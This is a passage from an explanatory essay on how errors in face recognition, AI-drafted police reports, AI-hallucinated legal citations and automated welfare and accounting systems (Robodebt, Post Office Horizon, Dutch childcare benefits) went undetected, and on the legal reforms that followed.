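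Elsewhere, defendants may not be able to find out whether a search took place. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) cites a 2025 Michigan appeals decision as an example of courts rejecting requests for this information as "too speculative". The reasoning is circular if police have left the search out of their reports, because the defendant then has no evidence of it. Garvie suggests that lawyers ask about face recognition in every case where identity is in dispute and police have a picture of the culprit. A standard request would take far less time than a full challenge to the software, so even a busy public defender might manage it. But few agencies have rules on keeping search records, and some results may no longer exist when the request arrives.

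### Limits on arrests

Police policies commonly describe a match as only a lead, but such a policy doesn't prevent a wrongful arrest if nobody checks whether officers follow it. When O'Connell applied for his warrant, Jacksonville Beach's policy called matches "strictly investigative leads" but allegedly didn't say what further evidence officers needed. Florence's policy barred detectives from relying on a match alone to establish identity, according to Osorio's complaint. In a Nevada lawsuit, Jason Killinger's lawyers say the Reno officer who arrested him accepted full responsibility under oath in January 2026 and agreed that the match had needed corroboration, Biometric Update reports.

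At least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, ban police from using face recognition, according to the ACLU. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. The ACLU of Maryland says the state's 2024 law is too weak because it doesn't specify what investigation must follow a match. Detroit and Indiana have a more precise rule, which bars police from making an arrest based only on a match followed by a photo line-up. Detroit adopted its rule after settling with Robert Williams. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

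On November 6, 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused for now to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they violated a clearly established right. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied on the software alone.

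The Kentucky ruling states a clear principle, but its standard may be easy to meet. In August 2025 another federal judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over her arrest for a carjacking in Detroit. The victim had picked Woodruff from a photo line-up after the face search, and the judge found that she hadn't shown that police lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Her lawyer planned to appeal. If courts accept such a line-up as corroboration, police can meet the Kentucky standard by showing the look-alike to a witness, a gap that the rule in Detroit and Indiana closes.

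An Ohio judge took a similar view of an uncorroborated match in the murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert, likening it to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The comparison is useful because police already know they have to back up an anonymous tip with evidence that doesn't depend on the informant being right.

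### Protection before an early plea

Most of these protections come too late for someone who pleads guilty within days of arrest. Few defendants could request search records, argue about them and receive them in that time. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled five years after the Jersey City shooting, and its reasoning concerns what a defendant needs for a fair trial.

*Brady* doesn't reliably get a search disclosed before a plea either. *United States v. Ruiz* allows prosecutors to withhold impeachment evidence until after a plea, and federal courts disagree about whether they must disclose exculpatory evidence sooner. Even if every court required earlier disclosure, a prosecutor couldn't disclose a candidate list that police never put in the file. A state can require more disclosure than the federal Constitution does, but this helps the defendant only if the material arrives before the plea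 offer expires.

Lawsuits like Osorio's can't undo a guilty plea, though they may discourage other officers from relying on a match alone. Someone who pleads guilty will also find it very hard to bring such a lawsuit, because a claim for malicious prosecution generally requires that the criminal case ended without a conviction.

Prosecutors offered Parks six years if he pleaded guilty and said they would otherwise seek 20, according to Biometric Update. If he expected the full 20 years after a conviction at trial, the plea offered a shorter expected sentence as long as his chance of conviction was above 30% (6 ÷ 20). He considered pleading guilty but did not, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Had he taken the plea, his arrest would probably not be on any list of false matches.

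Rules that apply before the arrest are much more useful to people in this position. A ban prevents the search, though another agency can still run one and pass on a name. The Detroit and Indiana rule forces police to look for evidence other than resemblance while phone records and shop footage still exist. Disclosing the search in the arrest report would also help, because a defence lawyer with only a few hours for the case would know which evidence to question first. Miami's promise to disclose every search could have the same effect if the information reaches the defence before the first plea offer.

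## AI-written police reports and court filings

Software now drafts some police reports, and a defence lawyer with little time usually starts with the report. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that it is often the only official record of an incident. Judges and lawyers rely on it for decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea offers, so a false sentence can affect every later step.

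### From recording to report

The best-known tool is Draft One, from Axon, which also sells police body cameras. Hundreds of US police departments use it, according to Fradella and White's *AI is writing police reports* (2026).

When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and speech recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed gaps where the officer needs to add details. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the text, copies it into the department's records system and signs off on it. A supervisor then reviews the report.

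Draft One works only from audio, so if an officer sees a knife on a table but doesn't mention it aloud, the draft will leave it out. Anchorage's deputy police chief described this problem after the department tested the tool, according to EFF, a digital rights organization.

Speech recognition can also fail before the language model starts writing. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested a different transcription program on body-camera footage. The program did well on routine traffic stops but worse in chaotic scenes, where it repeated phrases or missed key details. The language model can then add its own errors, as the ACLU (2024) warned.

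### One misheard word

Suppose police respond to a fight outside a bar. An officer asks a man whether he threw the first punch, and he answers, "I didn't." A bus drives past, and the software transcribes his answer as "I did." The draft report then states that the man admitted throwing the first punch. Someone reading the transcript might question a two-word answer on a noisy street, but the sentence in the report doesn't show that the audio was poor.

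The officer has the best chance of catching an error in the draft, because they were there and can replay the recording. But they may have spoken to six people that night, and replaying the footage uses up the time the software was supposed to save. Reading the draft can also change what they remember, as the experiment with false details in AI-generated reports found. The supervisor wasn't at the scene and has no particular reason to watch the video if the report reads well.

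If an AI-written police report wrongly says that a man confessed to assault, the prosecutor may file the charge and offer probation in exchange for a guilty plea. The defence lawyer may then warn him that a jury would probably believe the confession. If he insists that he never confessed, his lawyer has the first strong reason to listen to the recording, but may not have a copy. In Maricopa County's early plea courts, the offer expires before prosecutors have to hand the recording over. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the county's prosecutors emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in narratives.

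If the man refuses the offer, the trial may be a year away. Officers typically rely on their reports when they testify about old incidents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, so the officer could tell the jury about the confession and sincerely believe it happened. The defence would very likely play the recording and expose the mistake, but hardly any cases reach trial.

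### Errors that officers and prosecutors have found

Some mistakes are too absurd to miss. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that a draft police report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog, because the microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, found a more believable error. Draft One had wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene, according to a September 2024 memo that Criminal Legal News describes. The office decided not to accept AI-written narratives for the time being. This kind of error is still fairly easy to catch, since the officer's colleagues know who was at the scene.

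The most worrying example comes from Australia, where ABC News reported in October 2026 on an officer who was testing Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. In the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. Unlike the man outside the bar, someone accused in this way may not know what the woman told police, and so may have no reason to ask for that part of the recording. The officer caught the reversal during a test meant to find mistakes.

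These examples can't show how often such errors occur. To find out, someone would have to compare a random sample of finished reports with the recordings. The sample would need to include reports that officers wrote themselves, since those also contain mistakes and sometimes lies.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Axon mainly argues that paperwork keeps officers from police work. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told the Associated Press that officers spend half their day on data entry and that no Axon product had received a more positive reaction than its report-writing software, according to Fortune (2024). A Heber City sergeant said the software saved him six to eight hours a week.

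Axon also advertises a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues tested the claim with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. *No Man’s Hand* (2024), their randomized trial of 85 officers and 755 reports, used computer time stamps to measure how long each report took and found no improvement in speed. In a survey afterward, 48% of the officers who had used the tool still believed it had saved them time.

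According to the ACLU, a study of a different AI tool found that it added 18.5 minutes per incident. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, used another Axon product, Form One, which fills in standard forms. It got names and licence plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly, and one officer said a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon said Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

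The Manchester result is mildly reassuring about whether officers catch errors. Editing used up the time that drafting saved, so officers were apparently doing more than signing the draft. A department that actually cut its writing time by 82% would be more worrying, because its officers would have very little time to replay footage. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers wrote as little as 10% of the narrative themselves, according to Fradella and White, which is fine if they checked the rest.

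Supervisors can't be expected to catch the errors a careless officer misses. In the experiment by Adams and colleagues, supervisors approved AI-assisted reports as often as ordinary ones, although they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by an estimated margin that would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. But only 20 of the 80 reports were AI-assisted, and the supervisors were judging how accurate a report seemed, without the footage.

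Police departments reply that officers remain responsible for every word. In Aurora, Colorado, officers usually paste the draft into a separate document and revise it before filing, a police spokesman told Westword. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), which describes a rival tool on trial with 326 agencies, claims that the tool also protects suspects' rights. This is possible, since a draft based on the recording might include a denial that a hostile officer would have left out. But the paper's evidence is promising early feedback from police, who are poorly placed to judge whether the tool protects suspects' rights.

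### First drafts that disappear

A 2025 EFF investigation found that Draft One saves neither its original draft nor later edits, so the original is lost once an officer copies the text and closes the window. If an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could check afterwards whether they differed.

In the bar example, the recording would still prove that the man denied throwing the punch, but only the first draft could show where the false confession came from. If the draft already contained it, the software was at fault, and other reports may have similar mistakes. If the draft recorded a denial, the officer would have to explain the change. Without the draft, an officer may be blamed for the software's error, or can falsely blame the software for their own changes.

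Axon responds that police have never kept unfinished versions of reports. In a statement quoted in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company points out that an audit trail records each use of Draft One and that reports carry a disclaimer by default. The comparison with old drafts is weak because a lawyer can cross-examine an officer who wrote a draft, but not a language model. Smith said prosecutors never want an officer to testify that the AI wrote the report.

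Saved drafts would also make reports easy to audit. A department could compare 1,000 drafts with the final reports, see which officers never change anything, and check those officers' reports against the footage first.

### Rules on labels and drafts

California now requires police to keep AI-written drafts of their reports under SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Agencies had to adopt a policy by January 1, 2026. Police must state on the report that they used AI and keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, according to EFF, which supported the law. The law firm LCW reads the law as requiring them to keep every draft. The software must also record who used it, who made changes and which footage it drew on. An AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

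Utah's 2025 law is weaker. It requires a disclaimer and makes officers certify that they checked the report for accuracy, but it doesn't require them to keep the draft. Officers already sign their reports, so another certification may change little.

Labelling a report as AI-written at least prompts the defence to ask for the recording, whereas an undisclosed face search gives it no such prompt. But if nearly every report carries the label, lawyers with hundreds of clients will stop reacting to it. A rule that the AI draft must be kept is more valuable, although it helps a defendant only if the defence receives the draft before a plea.

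Elsewhere, much depends on local prosecutors. Prosecutors in King County refused AI narratives outright, while the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, urged caution as more Michigan departments adopted the tools, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). A refusal works only if police disclose which reports they wrote with AI, because the supervisors in Adams's experiment couldn't tell which reports were AI-written.

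### False citations by prosecutors

Language models also invent court decisions, and lawyers have repeatedly cited them in filings. By November 20, 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 569 rulings about such citations, according to *Kjoller v. Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter* (2025). ABA Journal reported around that time that only one of the cases involved prosecutors, and that it came from Israel.

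In August 2025, lawyers for Kyle Kjoller, who was in jail in Nevada County, California, on firearms charges, challenged his detention. The district attorney's office replied with a brief that cited eight cases. Three did not exist and three others did not support the claims they were cited for, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. Kjoller's public defender and Civil Rights Corps, a non-profit law firm, quickly noticed the errors, according to Government Technology. Another prosecutor in the office had recently made similar errors.

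The office first blamed clerical errors. In late 2025 it admitted that AI had caused false citations in another criminal case, but denied using it in Kjoller's. In February 2026 it conceded that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*.

Getting a court to act took much longer than finding the errors. The appeals court twice refused to impose sanctions but ordered a new bail hearing. A jury later convicted Kjoller of illegal gun possession. In January 2026, the California Supreme Court told the appeals court to make the prosecutors explain why they should not face sanctions. That August, a year after Kjoller's petition, the appeals court said it would appoint a referee to establish what had happened.

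His lawyers had asked for $23,000 for the time they spent uncovering the errors. At a hypothetical $500 an hour, that is 46 hours, more than three times what the 2023 workload study allows for an entire low-level misdemeanour. Documenting a pattern of errors and fighting about it in court is expensive, even though anyone with a legal database can see within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist.

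### The cost of a check

Checking a false fact in a police report can take hours from the start. The following formula gives the average time a lawyer needs to find one error:

time per error found = time per check ÷ (share of items with an error × chance of spotting it)

The table assumes that 5% of the items contain an error and that a check catches 80% of those errors. All the figures are invented.

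| What the lawyer checks | Time per check | Time per error found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight citations in a brief | 24 minutes | 10 hours |
| A police report, against 90 minutes of video from each of three officers | 4.5 hours | 112.5 hours |
| One disputed sentence, with a link to the right moment in the video | 5 minutes | About 2 hours |

A public defender at the 1973 caseload limit has 5.2 hours for a misdemeanour, so watching all the video in the second row would leave about 40 minutes for everything else. As the third row suggests, a simple improvement would be to link each important statement in a report to the moment in the recording when someone made it, since the software already produces a transcript. The lawyer would still have to listen to that moment, because the transcript would contain the same mistake as the report.

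Errors surface when someone can easily check for them and has a reason to do so. The other side in a lawsuit gains from exposing a false citation, and the judge risks embarrassment by repeating it. With police reports, the officer can check most easily but may see no need, while the defendant has the strongest reason to check but may not have the video or a lawyer with time to watch it. An invented case may also go unnoticed if one side has no lawyer, and the 569 false-citation decisions cover only errors that somebody caught and a court addressed.

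### The football match that never took place

A British case shows how an easily checked error can go uncaught until after the decision. In October 2025, authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had supported the ban with intelligence that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham. The two clubs had never played each other, and West Ham was playing the Greek club Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match, Gizmodo reports.

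Anyone checking a fixture list would have found the mistake in a minute. Maccabi's staff and supporters would have spotted it even faster, but they couldn't read the intelligence document. The officials who could read it apparently didn't check the claim in time, and the match went ahead on November 6 without the visiting fans.

The ban caused a national political dispute, so the material behind it received far more scrutiny than most police intelligence does. According to a UK Parliament report, the Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs, questioned the force, and the government commissioned a review by the police inspectorate. Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle* reports that Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the committee that no AI was involved and attributed the error to one person's Google search.

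According to Commsrisk, another interviewee told the inspectorate that the fictitious match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford confirmed this in a letter to the committee in January 2026 and apologized. Anyone could check that the match never happened, but tracing it to Copilot took an official inquiry with access to the people involved.

The invented match was only one of several problems the inspectorate found in the force's intelligence, so the ban might have gone ahead without it. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct said it was investigating three officers, a staff member and Guildford, who had left the force by then (IOPC, 2026). Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the false answer. A saved copy of Copilot's output could have shown where the match came from before Guildford gave MPs the wrong explanation.

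## Official inquiries into automated debt and accounting systems

The police inspectorate could trace the invented football match to Copilot because it had access to the people who prepared the intelligence. A national inquiry can also demand internal emails and legal advice, question officials under oath, and compare what they knew at the time with what they told the public. Australia's inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme that used software to raise false welfare debts, obtained over 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Britain's inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, reviewed more than 270,000 documents and heard 298 witnesses, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

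With that access, an inquiry can establish whether officials missed an error or knew about it and carried on. These cases are much better evidence of how a large error can last for years than of how many faulty systems are still running, because governments usually set up inquiries only after a scandal has become too big to ignore.

Most of the software was simple. Robodebt spread a person's income evenly over a period. The inquiry described it as "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Horizon was accounting software with bugs. The Dutch tax service wrongly demanded childcare benefits back from tens of thousands of parents. It did use a model that learned from data, but a harsh legal rule caused most of the financial damage.

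The lessons for AI are therefore mainly about institutions: who has to prove what, who sees the complaints, and what happens after someone wins a challenge. The software is less comparable. Proof that a fixed formula is wrong covers everyone it was used on, but a face recognition program can be wrong about one person and right about the next, so one proven error is weak evidence about other cases.

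### How averaging created false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits based on each fortnight's income. From July 2015 it compared the income people had reported with the annual totals their employers had given the tax office. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If the person gave no explanation that the department accepted, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit, according to the inquiry extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

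Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work for the other half and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 in a fortnight. He stays on his employer's books all year, so the tax record shows A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, an average of A$1,000.

| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging implied |
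| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty would raise it to A$6,435. The man reported his income honestly, his employer's total was correct, and the software made no arithmetic errors. Averaging would have worked if he had earned the same amount every fortnight. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) reports that the department's own data showed only 7% of its clients had earnings that stable.

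Before Robodebt, staff averaged income only occasionally, often with the person's agreement, and could ask employers for details. Robodebt made people prove their own earnings from up to five years earlier. Someone who had thrown away their payslips could know the debt was wrong but be unable to prove it.

The department had strong warnings before the launch. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, so the department was likely to calculate many of their debts by averaging. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it.

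When public criticism grew in early 2017, much of it concerned a "20 per cent error rate", because about 80% of the initial letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. The 20% figure greatly understated the problem because it counted only the people who had managed to explain the discrepancy and left out those among the other 80% whose debts were false.

### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

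People could take a Robodebt decision to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but only about 0.05% of the false debts reached it, according to a University of Sydney interview with the law professor Terry Carney. By contrast, appeals resolved about 7% of MiDAS's fraud findings in Michigan.

Carney had himself ruled against the scheme as a part-time tribunal member, but official figures support the estimate. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and 0.05% of those debts is about 400. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, told Parliament that the inquiry had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney counts 220 rulings against Robodebt, perhaps because he included only those that found the method unlawful.

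In March 2017, Carney ruled that an average could not prove a debt and told the department to recalculate using fortnightly salary records. A government lawyer concluded that the ruling contained no legal error, and the department did not appeal. It accepted the decision for that one person but went on averaging other people's income. The department repeatedly corrected individual cases in this way without correcting the system.

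The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its first-level decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out that an appeal to the second level would have made the cases public. The department also didn't tell other tribunal members about the rulings it had lost. A claimant in Perth could not know that someone in Sydney had already won the same argument, and the tribunal member hearing the Perth case might not know either.

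The department argued that it could reject the tribunal's reasoning because not every member agreed with it. That disagreement was a good reason to ask a court for a final answer, but not to keep collecting the money. Officials also suggested that they had declined to appeal out of concern for the people who had won, but the inquiry found it reasonable to be cynical about this.

Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, testified that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Even if most of the staff had other duties, a few people could have looked for rulings on averaging. The branch did prepare summaries of the Robodebt cases, including the March ruling, and sent them to the department's chief lawyer.

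### What the departments concealed

In 2014, before the tribunal rulings, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had advised that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and promised "no change" in how officials assessed income.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, began looking into the scheme in early 2017 and asked for legal advice about averaging. Social Services first withheld its 2014 advice, then sent it with new advice that contradicted the 2014 advice and an explanation that the inquiry called dishonest. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and officials cited the Ombudsman's report for years as evidence in the scheme's favour. A failed external check like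 this can be worse than none, because it gives everyone else a reason to stop looking.

Robodebt ended because of two lawsuits. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the government cancelled her debt that May, before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato sued in June. The government cancelled her debt too, but refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken, so her case continued. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging was unlawful. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and later that month a court declared Amato's debt invalid.

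The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.772 billion, but it cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

### Reforms in Australia

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which were meant to help individual rulings lead to changes in the system. It recommended that agencies identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish first-level decisions that raise significant legal issues. It also recommended giving independent reviewers access to the rules behind automated decisions and creating a body to audit those decisions.

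The Australian Government accepted 56 of the recommendations in full or in principle. It did not accept the proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. In October 2024, the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and it has more ways to refer important cases upwards.

Agencies have been slower to change how they respond to rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide approach to improving decisions after tribunal cases. In October 2024, Social Services announced that it would review some old debts using its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal ruling in August had cast doubt on its method. The announcement was public, which gives affected people a chance to object.

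*Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) describes another fault in the same welfare system. Officials made a mistake in how they divided earnings between benefit periods, and it went undetected from 2004 to 2020. The software that suspends jobseekers' payments was also faulty. Jobseekers legally had 28 days after first being notified of a problem to get back in touch with their employment service, but the software started counting before the notification. This put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefits.

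In 2023 Carney believed the reforms would ensure that Robodebt could not happen again. Carney (2026) is much less confident, and argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms have restored ways to correct individual decisions but neglected harm to whole groups. The later view is more convincing because better appeals help only people who appeal, and hardly anyone with a Robodebt did.

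### Missing money at the Post Office

Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999 to record sales and cash in thousands of branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of these branches, had to make up shortfalls for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money from them, and it prosecuted some for theft, fraud or false accounting.

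False accounting was an especially dangerous charge. A sub-postmaster who couldn't explain a shortfall might sign off the accounts as balanced so that the branch could open the next day. Even if a software error had caused the shortfall, the declaration was still false. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, faced a theft charge over about £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop the theft charge. Many others also pleaded guilty, so no jury examined Horizon in their cases.

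In England and Wales, the Post Office usually brought these prosecutions itself. It had supplied the computer records, claimed to be the victim and decided whether to charge, so no independent prosecutor had to question the evidence.

Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number at about 1,000. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluded that senior Post Office staff should have known the system was faulty.

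### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. Prosecutors used to have to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament removed that requirement in 1999, according to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), just as Horizon was arriving in post offices. The PROBabLE Futures (2025) submission on computer evidence links the presumption to the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform.

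There was a reasonable case for the change, because requiring formal proof that every till or breath-test machine worked would waste a lot of court time, mostly on machines that had worked. But the presumption is unfair when only the prosecution has the records that could disprove it. A sub-postmaster could see a shortfall on the screen but not Fujitsu's list of known bugs. Without that list, a request for more information could look like guesswork. American courts have similarly dismissed some requests for face recognition records as "too speculative".

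The Post Office did not tell many defendants about known bugs, and for years it denied that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Lawyers for convicted sub-postmasters did not see that advice until 2020.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reports that the proposals would cover evidence generated by software, including AI output, but not evidence that a device only records. That boundary could be hard to draw because modern phone cameras also use software to alter pictures. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*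 calls for urgent reform and cites a bug in the courts' software that made evidence disappear.

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), closed to responses in April 2025. It was still listed as a closed call for evidence in 2026, after the government that started it had left office, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

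Removing the legal presumption that computers work correctly would help with errors like Horizon's but would not be enough for AI. A face recognition program that ranks an innocent look-alike first may be working as its developers intended. Robodebt's software also did what officials had designed it to do. Courts need to ask whether a program malfunctioned and also how often its output is wrong in cases like the defendant's.

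### How sub-postmasters proved that Horizon was faulty

Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 and represented himself in the High Court. He lost in 2007 and faced a bill of £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs. His defeat showed other sub-postmasters how much a challenge could cost, though it did not show that Horizon was reliable.

Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003 after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, spent years looking for others in the same position. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters. That year Bates and others formed a campaign group, and eventually 555 claimants sued together. An outside funder covered their legal costs, so they could afford experts to examine Fujitsu's technical records.

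After losing the first main judgment in March 2019, the Post Office asked the judge, Peter Fraser, to step down for alleged bias. Fraser refused, and an appeal judge, Peter Coulson, turned down the Post Office's request to challenge that decision. Someone later suggested that Coulson had backed Fraser out of friendship. Rose (2026), in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur*, treats that allegation as a slur.

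In December 2019, the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could create false shortfalls, and that its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. The ruling mattered more than the payment because it gave convicted sub-postmasters evidence to take to the Court of Appeal, which cleared Jo Hamilton and 38 others in April 2021.

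Most people had to apply individually to have their Horizon convictions quashed until May 2024, when Parliament passed a law that quashed them in bulk. The government accepted that the law might clear a few guilty people. This was reasonable, because the Post Office had handled so many cases badly that nobody could reliably separate the guilty from the innocent, and some sub-postmasters were dying before their appeals were heard.

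The law did not cover people convicted over shortfalls in Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. In June 2026 the Post Office faced criticism for objecting to a Capture appeal, according to *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026). A correction that covers everyone affected by one program can still leave out people the same organization accused using another.

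It is not yet known how many officials will face charges. Police were waiting for the Post Office Inquiry's final report, which was not due before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax service paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff examined the applications with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the service had discriminated by using whether someone held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator.

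The score led an official to ask for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. It did not itself create a debt; the official then decided whether the documents were good enough. Parents who went to court argued about missing receipts, usually without knowing that a model had selected them. The score could start a case without appearing in the evidence, as an undisclosed face search can.

The tax service then applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €9,000 and the parent must pay €1,000. If the parent can prove paying only €600, the tax service demands the full €9,000 back, even though only €400 is in doubt. Many families who had received benefits for several years had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and officials who suspected serious fault often refused them a repayment plan.

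Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the rule. Its judges read the legislation as requiring full repayment, with no room to consider proportionality. Each judgment that applied this interpretation became another precedent for it. The parent often had failed to prove the full payment, so the decision was correct under the court's interpretation. A judge who saw only one such case could treat a disastrous debt as an unfortunate exception.

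Maarten Bouwmeester, a researcher cited by Carney, attributes failed oversight of automated welfare to secrecy, political pressure for strict conditions, complicated appeals and too little legal aid. These obstacles were serious, but the Dutch case also shows that more appeals aren't enough if judges apply the same mistaken rule as the agency.

Parents, their lawyer Eva González Pérez, journalists and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept pressing for answers. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax service, advised it to compensate a group of parents. Her memo became public only in 2020. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

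### What exposed each error

| System | Why the checks failed | What broke the pattern | Time until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Few people appealed, and the department ignored the rulings it lost | Federal lawsuits, the second of which the government could not end by cancelling the debt | Over 4 years (July 2015 to November 2019) |
| Horizon | Guilty pleas, hidden records and the presumption that the computer worked | A lawsuit by 555 people with access to technical records | About 20 years (1999 to December 2019) |
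| Dutch childcare benefits | Courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule, and parents didn't know about the risk scores | Pressure from parents, journalists and members of parliament, followed by a change in the court's interpretation | About 6 years from the start of the risk model (2013 to October 2019) |

The errors in these systems were discovered by people who had found others with the same problem, or who had a case that the agency couldn't quietly settle. The official inquiries came later, and uncovered why the errors had lasted and who had known about them.

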